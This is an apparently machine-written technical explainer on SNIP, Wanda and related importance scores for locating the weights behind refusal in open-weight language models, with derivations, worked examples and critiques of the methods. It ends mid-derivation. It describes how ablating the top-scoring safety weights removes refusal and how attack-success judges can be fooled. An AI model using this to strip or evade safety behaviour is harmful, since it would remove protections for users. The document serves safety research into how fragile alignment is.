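# Importance scores for locating the weights behind refusal in language models

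## Background: refusal, weights and what an importance score measures

Refusal is when a language model declines a request that looks harmful, usually with an apology and a sentence of explanation. It depends on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. An importance score estimates how much a behaviour depends on a given weight or group of weights. Engineers devised these scores to decide which weights they could remove from a network without hurting its performance. Since 2024, safety researchers have also used them to find the weights behind refusal.

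If a small set of weights is responsible for refusal, that would help explain why lightly modifying a model so often weakens its refusals, and developers could try to protect those weights during later training. Computing the scores requires a copy of the weights, so the evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download. Nearly all of it comes from small models with 1 to 13 billion weights. Whether the findings apply to the leading companies' much larger models is an open question.

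### Where the weights sit

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of blocks. Every block has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each token separately. Each part adds its output to the vector it received. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

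Most of the weights belong to linear layers, which multiply an input vector $x$ by a matrix $W$ to give an output $y = Wx$. Written out for a single output,

$$y_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j .$$

The weight $W_{ij}$ determines how strongly input $j$ affects output $i$, and row $i$ holds all the weights for output $i$. Setting $W_{ij}$ to zero subtracts $W_{ij}x_j$ from output $i$ without changing the layer's other outputs. Setting all of row $i$ to zero removes every input's contribution to output $i$. Researchers call either operation ablation. Its effect on the layer is easy to calculate, but its effect on the text the model writes is not, because every later block transforms the change. Importance scores estimate the effect of ablation with little compute, so researchers don't have to ablate billions of weights one at a time.

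Each block in the Llama models, which much of this literature uses, contains seven such matrices. In the attention part, the query and key projections determine how much each token draws on the others, the value projection determines what it draws, and the output projection writes the result back to the residual stream. In the MLP, the gate and up projections each map the vector to a longer one. The block applies a nonlinear function to the gate projection's result and multiplies it by the up projection's result, and the down projection then reduces the product to the original vector's length. Llama-2-7B has 32 blocks, and so 224 of these matrices.

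### What safety training changes

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token across a large body of text. They then shape how it answers in post-training, using supervised fine-tuning on example conversations and often reinforcement learning or preference optimisation, which favour answers that people or a reward program rate higher. Refusal comes mostly from post-training, as does over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

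One way to look for the weights behind refusal is to compare a model's weights before and after the training that teaches it to refuse. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared weights in this way for publicly released models. They found that reinforcement learning and preference stages left between 68.5% and 96% of weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The changes were scattered across nearly every matrix. Those stages taught mathematics and general helpfulness as well as caution, so a change in a weight doesn't show that the weight is involved in refusal. Weights can also appear unchanged because of rounding. Models commonly store weights in a 16-bit format, and *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026)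 shows that this format rounds away any update smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found that, at full precision, more than 99.4% of weights changed during reinforcement learning.

The size of a weight's change during safety training is also a poor guide to its importance for refusal. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) describes a safety-training method in which the largest relative changes were in the MLP's gate and up projections, and more in the deeper layers. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) measured effects instead. They took two pairs of models with the same architecture, one of each pair safety-trained, and copied selected weights from the trained model into the other. With all the MLP weights copied, the first pair's hybrid refused 19,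 17 and 27 out of 30 harmful prompts on three benchmarks; with all the attention weights copied, it refused 5, 2 and 10. This agrees with the first study about the MLP but not about depth, since the most useful group of MLP layers was layers 8 to 11, toward the front or middle of the stack. Both studies included the same 7-billion-weight starting model, though with different safety training.

Zong and colleagues also added safety-trained MLP layers in groups of four, choosing the best remaining group each time. In five of six searches, at least one addition lowered refusal. What a weight contributes depends on which other weights are present, which complicates any score that grades weights one by one.

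### From score to map

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) introduced importance scores to the study of refusal in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, which examined Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-2-13B-chat. Most later work either follows their procedure or disputes it.

Researchers first choose calibration data, the prompts (with or without responses) on which they compute the score. Wei and colleagues used safety data, which paired harmful instructions from AdvBench, a public list, with refusals by Llama-2-7B-chat itself, and utility data, which paired ordinary instructions with helpful answers. They drew 128 pairs for each computation. They scored every weight, ranked the weights within each row, and selected those above a threshold. Sparsity is the share of a model's weights that researchers select this way or set to zero.

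Many weights that score high on safety data also score high on utility data. To refuse a request for help with fraud, a model has to interpret the request and write a reply in decent English, and it needs the same abilities for every other task. Researchers therefore exclude the weights that rank high on utility data, leaving what this report calls the safety-only set. They then ablate or otherwise alter the selected weights and check whether refusal changes while utility, the model's general ability, is preserved. A score has causal validity if changing the weights it ranks high alters the behaviour more than changing suitable control weights, such as an equal number of random weights in the same layers.

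*How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?* (2026) still scores, ranks and subtracts in this way. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, also check whether different calibration data lead to the same weights. They measure overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the size of the sets' intersection divided by the size of their union. Two sets of 100 weights with 50 in common have an IoU of 50/150, or 0.33.

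Importance scores were originally used for pruning, which shrinks a model by removing the lowest-scoring weights. This works as long as those weights are dispensable. Localisation instead uses the highest-scoring weights to identify where a behaviour is located in the model. A score that works for pruning may not work for localisation, so Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) test the two ends of each ranking separately in *Faithfulness to Refusal*.

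Pruning can also lower a model's safety score when it isn't aimed at refusal. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed whole blocks from four small models purely to save space. The safety score, which averages refusal of unsafe prompts with compliance on harmless ones, fell in every model, to between 29% and 64% of its original margin above chance. A drop in refusal after removing weights is therefore weak evidence that those weights served refusal in particular, unless a comparable removal elsewhere reduces refusal less.

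### Four combinations, three methods

Wei and colleagues classified their methods by what they measure and what they remove. The methods measure how removing part of the model changes either the layer's immediate output or the loss, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the calibration response. They remove either single weights or directions. A direction is a pattern across all of a layer's outputs, and removing it deletes the part of the output that follows that pattern.

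| | Single weights | Directions |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the layer's output | Wanda | ActSVD |
| Change in the loss | SNIP | none |

Wei and colleagues took SNIP and Wanda from the pruning literature and introduced ActSVD. They left the fourth cell empty because differentiating the loss with respect to a set of directions was technically difficult. Their main finding was that the regions serving only safety make up about 3% of weights, or 2.5% of directions.

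### "Neuron" has several meanings

Wei and colleagues call a single weight a "neuron", a usage few others share. In SafeNeuron, one of the methods that Li and colleagues compared, the word means a row or column of a matrix. *SafeNexus* (2026) uses it for a row of the up or gate projection. Eswar and colleagues use it for a row of any of the seven matrices, and warn that they do not mean an activation unit, which is one number that the network computes while processing a token. In other papers the word does mean an activation unit. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) selects MLP units by what each one writes to the residual stream. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) defines a neuron as one scalar feature at a given layer, component and channel, and cites Wei and colleagues for the definition, although theirs is different.

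This confusion makes percentages hard to compare. An attention matrix in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 rows of 4,096 weights. Removing 3% of its weights, spread evenly, takes about 123 weights from every row and changes every output slightly. Removing 3% of its rows deletes the same number of weights but sets 123 outputs to zero and leaves the other 3,973 unchanged. Removing 2.5% of its directions, about 100, can alter every weight in the matrix. Removing 3% of MLP activation units involves no attention weights. A claim that refusal occupies "3% of neurons" is therefore hard to interpret unless the unit is clear. In this report, "weight" always means one number in a matrix and "row" always means a full row of a matrix, even where the original paper uses a different term.

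### Measuring refusal

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model fails to refuse, or answers harmfully, according to a stated judge. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the common version as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{some attempt } t \le K \text{ has } J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1\big],$$

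where $q_i$ is one of $n$ requests, $y_{it}$ is the model's response on attempt $t$, and the judge $J$ returns 1 for a success. The number of attempts $K$ matters a good deal. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.1, five attempts give at least one success 41% of the time. Wei and colleagues report three rates on 100 AdvBench prompts, one of them with five samples per prompt, and that rate is not comparable with a single-sample one.

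The choice of judge matters more. Wei and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the response lacked stock refusal phrases. Such keyword judges are popular because they are free to use and always give the same verdict on the same response; the one in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) checks for 30 phrases and labelled about 215,000 responses. But a response can lack these phrases and still not answer the request. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small models and found a mean success rate of 68.3% by keywords, 20.0% by a trained classifier, and 26.8% by a language model that also graded how specific and convincing each answer was. For one attack, which translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong, the rate was 96.0% by keywords and 2.7% by the language model. Many of the responses that the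 keyword judge counted as successes only translated the request back into English.

For work on weights, the worst case is gibberish, because deleting weights easily produces it. A model too damaged to write a refusal can then get the same score as one that has only stopped refusing. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model, after an overly strong intervention on its internal activity, answered a harmful request with little but the word "the" repeated. String matching and Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, both classified this as a successful jailbreak, while the classifier from the HarmBench benchmark did not.

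Keyword judges can also mistake a harmful answer for a refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) shows a response that opens with a refusal and then supplies the harmful content. Some newer judges account for broken text, such as the one in *Residual Paving* (2026), which has a separate label for empty, repetitive or nonsensical output. Eswar and colleagues use a trained refusal classifier and report its results alongside over-refusal and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

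### Measuring utility

Common utility measures can fail to show that a model is broken. Wei and colleagues averaged accuracy over six multiple-choice benchmarks (BoolQ, RTE, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA). Three offer two options and three generally offer four, so random guessing would score about 0.375. The intact Llama-2-7B-chat scored 0.58. An edited model that scores 0.50 has kept 86% of that score but only about 61% of the margin over guessing. When Wei and colleagues removed the top-scoring safety weights without sparing those that also serve utility, the model lost refusal completely, but its accuracy also fell to about 0.35, roughly the level of guessing, so we can infer little about refusal from that result.

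Multiple-choice tests also don't require the model to write a paragraph. After Dhoka and colleagues cut two of the sixteen blocks from Llama-3.2-1B, the model kept 76% of its score on MMLU, a four-option test of knowledge, but that score was no better than chance. It kept 7% of its score on school mathematics problems, where it had to work out and write an answer, and could no longer produce a correct function call.

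## Gradient times weight: the SNIP score

SNIP estimates how much a model's loss would change if someone set a single weight to zero. For a harmful prompt $x$ and a refusal $r$ of $T$ tokens, the loss is the negative log-likelihood

$$L = -\log p(r \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(r_t \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1}).$$

If ablating a weight raises $L$, the model has become less likely to write that refusal. $L$ covers every token of the refusal, including the explanation that follows "I am sorry". Wei and colleagues also tried safety data with only the opening judgement, and their ablations gave similar results.

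### Deriving the score

The gradient $\partial L/\partial W_{ij}$ is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. Ablation changes the weight by $-W_{ij}$, and a Taylor expansion gives the resulting change in loss:

$$L(W_{ij}{=}0) - L = -W_{ij}\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} + \frac{1}{2}W_{ij}^2\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial W_{ij}^2} - \cdots$$

SNIP keeps the first term and discards the rest, which amounts to assuming that the loss follows a straight line from the weight's present value down to zero. The score is the size of that term:

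$$s_{ij} = \left| W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} \right|.$$

If a weight is 0.02 and its gradient is −0.5, setting the weight to zero is predicted to raise the loss by 0.01, which would make the refusal about 1% less probable.

This estimate is attractive because it needs little compute. One forward and one backward pass through the model give the gradients of all its weights. Ablating the weights in Llama-2-7B's blocks one at a time would take roughly 6.5 billion forward passes for each refusal. Wei and colleagues' typical pruning experiment on that model took about 12 minutes on one GPU.

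Since the layer computes $y_i = \sum_j W_{ij}x_j$ at every token, the chain rule breaks the gradient into two parts:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \sum_t \delta_{i,t}\,x_{j,t}, \qquad \delta_{i,t} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_{i,t}}.$$

Here $x_{j,t}$ is input $j$ at token $t$, and the output gradient $\delta_{i,t}$ is the rate at which the loss changes with output $i$ at that token. The sum includes the prompt's tokens because how the model processes the prompt affects the refusal. A weight scores high when its contributions to the output, $W_{ij}x_{j,t}$, occur at tokens where the loss is sensitive to that output, and their effects on the loss add up across tokens rather than cancel.

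### One row worked through

Consider a row with three weights, two tokens, and an output gradient of 0.3 at both tokens.

| | Weight 3.0 | Weight −0.5 | Weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input at token 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Input at token 2 | −1 | 4 | 10 |
| Gradient | 0.3 × (1 − 1) = 0 | 0.3 × (4 + 4) = 2.4 | 0.3 × (0 + 10) = 3.0 |
| Predicted change in loss after ablation | 0 | +1.2 | −0.3 |
| SNIP score | 0 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

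The largest weight scores zero because its predicted effects on the loss cancel. Removing it lowers the output by 3 at token 1 and raises it by 3 at token 2, which gives predicted loss changes of −0.9 and +0.9. Yet removing this weight changes the layer's output more than removing either of the other weights, and the Wanda score, which uses the size of the inputs instead of the gradient, ranks it first.

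The table's last two rows differ only in sign, but the difference matters. Removing the weight −0.5 makes the refusal less probable, so that weight supports refusal, while the weight 0.1 opposes it, because removing that weight makes the refusal more probable. The SNIP scores, 1.2 and 0.3, don't show which weight supports refusal and which opposes it.

### From untrained image classifiers to chat models

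In *SNIP*, short for single-shot network pruning, Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018) pruned networks before training them. They multiplied each weight $w_j$ by a switch $c_j$, which is 1 when the connection is present and 0 when it is deleted. The derivative of the loss with respect to the switch, taken at $c_j = 1$, is $w_j\,\partial L/\partial w_j$. They computed this derivative on one batch of 100 or 128 images and used its absolute value as the score, because they had no use for the sign. They kept the connections with the largest scores, deleted the others, and trained the remaining network in the usual way. They also divided each score by the sum of all the scores, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

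Because an untrained network has no behaviour to locate, the score could only show which connections the loss responded to. Lee and colleagues argued that a connection with a strong effect in either direction should stay, so that training could adjust its weight. They contrasted this with scores from the late 1980s and 1990, which needed a trained network because they kept the sign to find the parts whose removal would do the least damage.

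Wei and colleagues applied the score to finished chat models, where only a weight's current effect matters. No later training will turn a weight that opposes refusal into one that supports it, so the original reason for ignoring the sign no longer holds.

Lee and colleagues also chose random initial weights that kept signals at a similar variance in every layer, so that they could compare scores across the whole network. Training doesn't preserve that balance. Wei and colleagues avoid the comparison by ranking weights within each row. Before they subtract the utility weights, every row therefore supplies the same share of top-scoring weights, even a row that has no bearing on refusal, so the ranking at that stage can't show which layers matter.

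### Absolute value first, average second

A single refusal is too little data, so Wei and colleagues average over $n$ of them. They take the absolute value for each refusal before averaging:

$$\bar{s}_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n}\left|W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L(x_m, r_m)}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|.$$

They adopted this order from *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019), which scored attention heads, the units that work in parallel inside a transformer's attention layers. Michel and colleagues found the absolute value crucial because, without it, large positive and negative contributions from different examples would cancel. *Stability Based Filter Pruning for Accelerating Deep CNNs* (2018) similarly points out that in image networks, a weight's gradient can average zero over the data even though the weight matters for individual images.

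The ranking in the worked row depends on how the tokens are grouped into refusals. If its two tokens came from separate refusals, each with its own absolute value, the average scores would be 0.9, 0.6 and 0.15, and the weight 3.0 would move from last place to first. Taking the absolute value for each refusal prevents cancellation between refusals, but tokens within one refusal can still cancel because the backward pass has already summed over them.

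Other scores with similar names use a different order. *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning* (2025) describes a common "Taylor importance" that averages over the data before taking the absolute value. This order could be a serious problem on refusal data. Wei and colleagues used refusals that Llama-2-7B-chat had written itself, and when responses are random samples from a model, the gradient of their log-likelihood averages exactly zero for every weight. This is because the probabilities of all possible responses must sum to one, so a change that makes some responses more probable makes others less probable. Wei and colleagues kept only refusals, so the result holds only approximately for their data, but an average that kept the sign would still be largely sampling noise.

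The average of the absolute values doesn't vanish. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, worked out what it measures in a trained network, where the average gradient is also close to zero. If the first-order effects follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, their average absolute value is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.8\sigma$. The score then reflects how much a weight's effect varies between examples. On refusals the model wrote itself, a weight could score high because it strongly influences which refusal the model writes, even if it has little influence on whether the model refuses.

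### Losing the sign

Weights and larger components that work against a behaviour are common enough to matter. Michel and colleagues removed each of 96 attention heads in turn from the encoder of an English-to-French translation model. Only eight removals had a statistically significant effect on translation quality, and four of those improved it. An absolute score would not distinguish those four heads from the four whose removal made translation worse.

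For pruning, this is a minor fault. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025), which also scores attention heads by absolute value, notes that removing a head can lower the loss on some samples. It calls the score conservative, because at worst an engineer keeps a head that the model would do better without. Molchanov and colleagues (2016) measured the true change in loss from removing parts of an image network, and found that pruning by the absolute size of that change preserved accuracy better than pruning by its signed value. Pruning aims to leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so a large change in loss in either direction is a reason to keep a part.

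Localisation uses the other end of the ranking, where the fault matters more. The top-scoring weights may include some that support refusal and some that oppose it, and their effects offset each other when they are ablated together. If refusal barely changes, the weights may be irrelevant, or they may be relevant but have opposing effects. If refusal collapses, the weights that supported it must have outweighed the others, but the set still can't be treated as a list of weights that support refusal.

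Keeping the sign is easy, since SNIP computes $-W_{ij}\,\partial L/\partial W_{ij}$ before taking the absolute value. But as explained above, the signed effects tend toward zero when averaged over a model's own responses. A useful signed score therefore needs to use something other than the likelihood of refusals the model wrote itself, such as the difference between refusing and complying.

### Where a zero gradient misleads

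A weight can have a gradient of zero and still be essential. Suppose two weights $a$ and $b$ produce refusal with strength

$$R = \min(1,\ a + b), \qquad a = b = 1.$$

The sum is 2, well above the cap of 1, so a small change to either weight does not change $R$. So both gradients, and therefore both SNIP scores, are zero. But removing both weights lowers $R$ from 1 to 0 and ends refusal.

Removing $a$ alone leaves $R = \min(1, 1) = 1$, exactly as its score predicts, and the same is true of $b$. The mistake is to infer from these two correct results that both weights can be removed together, so a more accurate approximation wouldn't help. Someone who ablated every weight one at a time, using an enormous amount of compute, would also conclude that neither matters.

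With $a = 2$ and $b = 0$, the approximation itself fails. The gradient for $a$ is still zero, but removing $a$ alone now ends refusal. As $a$ falls from 2 to 0, refusal strength stays at 1 until $a$ reaches 1, then drops to zero. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along such a path, so it detects the effect in both cases.

Real models contain this kind of redundancy. *HydraHead* (2026), which looks for the attention heads that Qwen3-1.7B uses to retrieve facts from long texts, warns that measuring a head's role by removing it gives too low an estimate when a backup head takes over. It treats the ranks of individual heads as noisy and relies on the selected group instead. *HydraHead* studies retrieval, but safety training changes weights in nearly every matrix, so refusal could easily have backups too.

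The likelihood loss also has a flat region. Before a model chooses a token, it gives each candidate a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. If the correct token has probability $p$, the derivative of the loss with respect to its logit is $-(1-p)$. At $p = 0.5$ that is −0.5, and at $p = 0.999$ it is −0.001, which is 500 times smaller in magnitude. A well-trained chat model may give "I cannot" a probability close to 1 at the start of its reply to a harmful request, so those words contribute very little to the gradient. Later tokens, where two ways of phrasing the explanation have similar probabilities, contribute far more. Weights that make the model refuse can therefore score lower than weights that affect only the wording.

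### Second-order corrections

Researchers knew about curved losses and interacting weights long before SNIP. For a set $S$ of weights $w_k$ with gradients $g_k$, the expansion up to second order is

$$\Delta L \approx -\sum_{k \in S} w_k g_k + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k \in S}\sum_{l \in S} w_k w_l H_{kl}, \qquad H_{kl} = \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w_k\,\partial w_l}.$$

The matrix $H$ is called the Hessian. Its diagonal entries describe how the loss curves as one weight changes, and its off-diagonal entries describe how the effect of changing one weight depends on another.

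Curvature can overturn a SNIP ranking. In the worked row, suppose the output gradient at each token rises by 0.3 for every unit increase in the output there. The estimated change in loss from each ablation then gains a term equal to 0.15 times the squared change in output, summed over the two tokens. The estimates become 2.7 for the weight 3.0, 2.4 for the weight −0.5 and −0.15 for the weight 0.1, so the weight 3.0 now has the largest estimated effect despite its SNIP score of zero.

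Interactions between weights matter just as much. Take two weights of 1 with zero gradients and diagonal Hessian entries of 1. Removing either alone raises the loss by 0.5, so adding the two estimates gives a rise of 1 for the pair. The pair's true second-order effect is 1.9 if the off-diagonal entry is 0.9, but only 0.1 if it is −0.9. SNIP ignores these off-diagonal terms, although researchers usually ablate millions of weights together.

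In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), Le Cun, Denker and Solla used only the Hessian's diagonal entries and scored each weight by $\frac{1}{2}w_k^2H_{kk}$. They dropped the first-order term because the average gradient is close to zero once training has converged. SNIP keeps this term. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second Order Derivatives for Network Pruning*, objected to the diagonal approximation and used the full Hessian. They compared their method with Optimal Brain Damage and with deleting the smallest weights, on a tiny network trained to compute XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). Only the full Hessian led to the correct deletions every time. Their score, $w_k^2/(2[H^{-1}]_{kk})$, assumes that the remaining weights adjust to compensate for the deletion. Ablation studies of refusal leave the remaining weights unchanged, so this score would tend to understate the damage from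 ablation.

A full Hessian for 6.5 billion weights would be impractically large, with about $4 \times 10^{19}$ entries. The diagonal is far smaller but can still be slow to compute. In Molchanov and colleagues' 2016 implementation, Optimal Brain Damage scores took 30 times as long to compute as first-order scores, though they noted that a better implementation might take only 50% longer. *Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation* (2026) still describes second-order methods as computationally demanding, and adds that even first-order gradients require substantial computation and memory.

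For image networks, the first-order estimate works well and takes less compute than the second-order one. Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, compared both estimates with the measured effect of removing filters, which are groups of weights that detect a visual pattern. On large networks, the estimates' rankings correlated with the measured ranking at above 0.93. In a small network where they could run every method, pruning by measured effect did best, followed by the second-order estimate, with the first-order estimate close behind. They usually removed about 2% of filters at a time, retraining as they went, because each filter's contribution changed as others were removed. They did not test single weights in a language model, or a behaviour as narrow as refusal.

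The same paper connects squared gradients to Fisher information, a statistical measure of how strongly a model's probabilities respond to its weights. This connection gives SNIP some support beyond its first-order derivation. When responses are random samples from the model, the average of $g_k^2$ equals the average of $H_{kk}$. The Optimal Brain Damage score is then half the average squared SNIP score, and the two methods should rank weights in a similar order. SNIP may therefore capture some curvature when it is computed on refusals the model wrote itself. It still leaves out interactions between weights, and it estimates how far ablation would move the model from its current distribution of responses, regardless of direction.

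Recomputing the scores during pruning is a less computationally demanding way to account for interactions. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, applied SNIP to trained image networks, replacing the loss with the activity of a chosen internal feature. Because SNIP estimates a weight's importance in the full network rather than the sparse one left after pruning, they also tested FORCE, a variant that prunes in stages and recalculates the scores at each stage. The two methods preserved the features about equally well, and both did better than keeping the largest weights. However, the experiment kept the high-scoring parts and deleted the rest, whereas work on refusal mostly deletes the high-scoring parts, so the result is weak evidence about whether recalculation would help in that work.

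Second-order terms also have limits. The survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) lists the assumptions behind them, including that the weights change only slightly and that the Hessian stays constant during the change. Setting a large weight to zero can violate both. In the $\min(1, a+b)$ example, every second derivative at $a = b = 1$ is zero, so even the full Hessian can't show that removing both weights would end refusal.

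### The plain gradient

Recent comparisons also include a simpler score, $|\partial L/\partial W_{ij}|$, called GMT after Gradient-Mask Tuning. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced this training method in *Enhancing Large Language Model Performance with Gradient-Based Parameter Selection* to update only the weights that matter most for a task. They estimate the effect of removing a weight to first order, as SNIP does, and get $-W_{ij}\,\partial L/\partial W_{ij}$. They then drop the factor $W_{ij}$ and rank weights by the gradient's size alone.

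Ranking by the plain gradient makes sense for choosing weights to train. A training step moves a weight by a small amount that needn't be related to its current value, and the gradient gives the effect of such a move. Ablation sets the weight to zero, so the size of the move depends on the weight's current value. In the worked row, the plain gradient is (0, 2.4, 3.0), which ranks the weight 0.1 first, although zeroing it changes the loss by only a quarter as much as zeroing the weight −0.5. Lee and colleagues warned against confusing the plain gradient, which measures the response to an additive change in a weight, with the SNIP derivative, which measures the response to a proportional change.

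GMT also averages gradients over batches of data before taking the absolute value. This suits training, where the update follows the average gradient. But on a model's own refusals, the average is close to zero, so a ranking based on it may depend a good deal on which examples were sampled.

*Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the plain gradient as assuming that every weight is likely to move the same distance, and SNIP as assuming a distance proportional to the weight's size. The paper proposes a third score, which multiplies the gradient by a standard deviation $\sigma$ computed from the model's weights and replaces the likelihood loss with a safety rating from a judge model. $\sigma$ has to describe a group of weights, because a single number has no standard deviation. If that group is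 a whole matrix, $\sigma$ affects only comparisons between matrices, and the ranking within each matrix is that of the plain gradient of the safety rating. The paper's tests added random noise to the chosen weights instead of zeroing them, and SNIP's choices weakened refusal more than the plain gradient's on every model. If the noise was equally large for every weight, a first-order approximation would predict the opposite.

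## Weight size times input activity: the Wanda score

Wanda measures how much a layer's output would change if a single weight were set to zero. It multiplies the size of the weight by the activity of its input, and needs no loss or gradient. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a way to shrink models without retraining them. The name is short for "pruning by weights and activations", where activations are the numbers that pass between layers as a model runs.

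### Changing the output as little as possible

Let $X_j$ be the list of values that input $j$ takes over the calibration tokens, and let $\|X_j\|$ be its norm, the square root of the sum of its squares. Setting $W_{ij}$ to zero changes output $i$ at token $t$ by $-W_{ij}x_{j,t}$. The squared change, added up over the tokens, is

$$\sum_t (W_{ij}\,x_{j,t})^2 = W_{ij}^2\,\|X_j\|^2,$$

and its square root is the Wanda score:

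$$s_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\cdot\|X_j\|.$$

The Wanda score of a single weight is exactly the size of the change in the layer's output when only that weight is removed. *Symmetric Pruning for Large Language Models* (Yi and Richtárik, 2025) derives the score as a special case of a more general pruning problem. Sun and colleagues relate it to Optimal Brain Damage. If the loss is the squared change in one layer's output, the weight's diagonal Hessian entry is $2\|X_j\|^2$, and the Optimal Brain Damage score is the Wanda score squared.

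Input activity matters a lot in pruning, because a small weight on a very active input can contribute more than a large weight on a quiet one. Sun and colleagues removed half the weights in LLaMA-7B, ranking them within rows. Perplexity rose from 5.68 to 7.26 with Wanda, and to 13.41 when they ranked by weight size alone. Measuring input activity with the L2 norm worked better than the alternatives they tried, and they guessed that its smoothness was the reason. *STADE* (Coello de Portugal Mecke, Alyoussef and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler explanation, that the norm follows from measuring the change in output by its square.

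Approximation enters when several weights go at once. Wei and colleagues state the aim as choosing which weights to keep so that the squared change in the whole layer's output is as small as possible. For a set $S$ of weights removed from row $i$, that change is

$$\Big\|\sum_{j \in S} W_{ij}X_j\Big\|^2 = \sum_{j \in S} W_{ij}^2\|X_j\|^2 + 2\sum_{\substack{j,k \in S\\ j<k}} W_{ij}W_{ik}\,(X_j\cdot X_k).$$

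Wanda uses the first sum and ignores the second, which depends on whether the inputs are active at the same tokens.

### The worked row again

Here are the Wanda scores for the three-weight row from the SNIP section, with the SNIP scores for comparison.

| | Weight 3.0 | Weight −0.5 | Weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs at the two tokens | 1, −1 | 4, 4 | 0, 10 |
| Norm of the input | 1.41 | 5.66 | 10 |
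| Wanda score | 4.24 | 2.83 | 1.00 |
| SNIP score | 0 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

The weight 3.0 ranks first under Wanda and last under SNIP. Removing this weight changes the output by −3 and then +3. Wanda squares these changes before adding them, so they can't cancel as they do in SNIP.

The row also shows the effect of the ignored second sum. The weight −0.5 contributes −2 to the output at each token, and the weight 0.1 contributes 0 at the first token and 1 at the second. Removing both changes the output by 2 and 1, a norm of 2.24. That is less than the 2.83 from removing the weight −0.5 alone, because the two contributions partly cancel at the second token.

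### One row at a time, in one pass

Sun and colleagues compare each weight only with the others in its row, and remove the same share from every row. On LLaMA-7B at 50% sparsity, this gave a perplexity of 7.26, against 7.95 when weights were compared across the whole matrix. The aim of preserving the layer's output would seem to favor whole-matrix comparison, because the squared change in output adds up over rows. Sun and colleagues saw no such advantage for row-wise comparison in image classifiers and suggested the advantage might be peculiar to language models. Wei and colleagues adopted row-wise ranking because of Sun and colleagues' pruning result, so the evidence for using it to locate refusal is about which weights a model can spare.

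The score takes very little computing. The program keeps one running sum of squares for each input of each matrix as the calibration text passes through the model. A query projection in Llama-2-7B has about 16.8 million weights but only 4,096 inputs, so it needs only 4,096 sums. Sun and colleagues computed the scores for LLaMA-7B in 0.54 seconds, not counting the forward pass. SparseGPT, an earlier method that uses the full Hessian of the same squared change, took 203 seconds. Wanda also needs little calibration data. A single sequence gave a perplexity of 7.66, not much worse than the 7.26 from the usual 128 sequences.

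In practice, Wei and colleagues work one block at a time. They score and prune the block's seven matrices, recompute its output, and pass that output to the next block. The scores in later blocks therefore depend on inputs from blocks that have already lost weights. Ordinary pruning removes the least important weights, so these inputs change little. Removing the highest-scoring weights instead may change them a great deal, and the ranking in block 20 would then reflect damage to the 19 blocks before it.

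### How SNIP and Wanda are related

At a single token, Wanda and SNIP rank the weights in a row identically, because SNIP is then $|W_{ij}|\,|\delta_i|\,|x_j|$ and every weight in the row shares the same output gradient $\delta_i$. *MaZO* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a method for choosing which weights to fine-tune, uses this fact to save computation. It replaces the gradient of a row's weights with the row's input, since it needs only relative values within the row. The paper notes that the resulting scores can't be compared between rows.

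With more than one token the output gradient changes from token to token, and the shortcut is no longer exact. Write $\delta_i$ for the list of output gradients over the tokens of one example. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that the product of two lists summed over their entries can't exceed the product of their norms,

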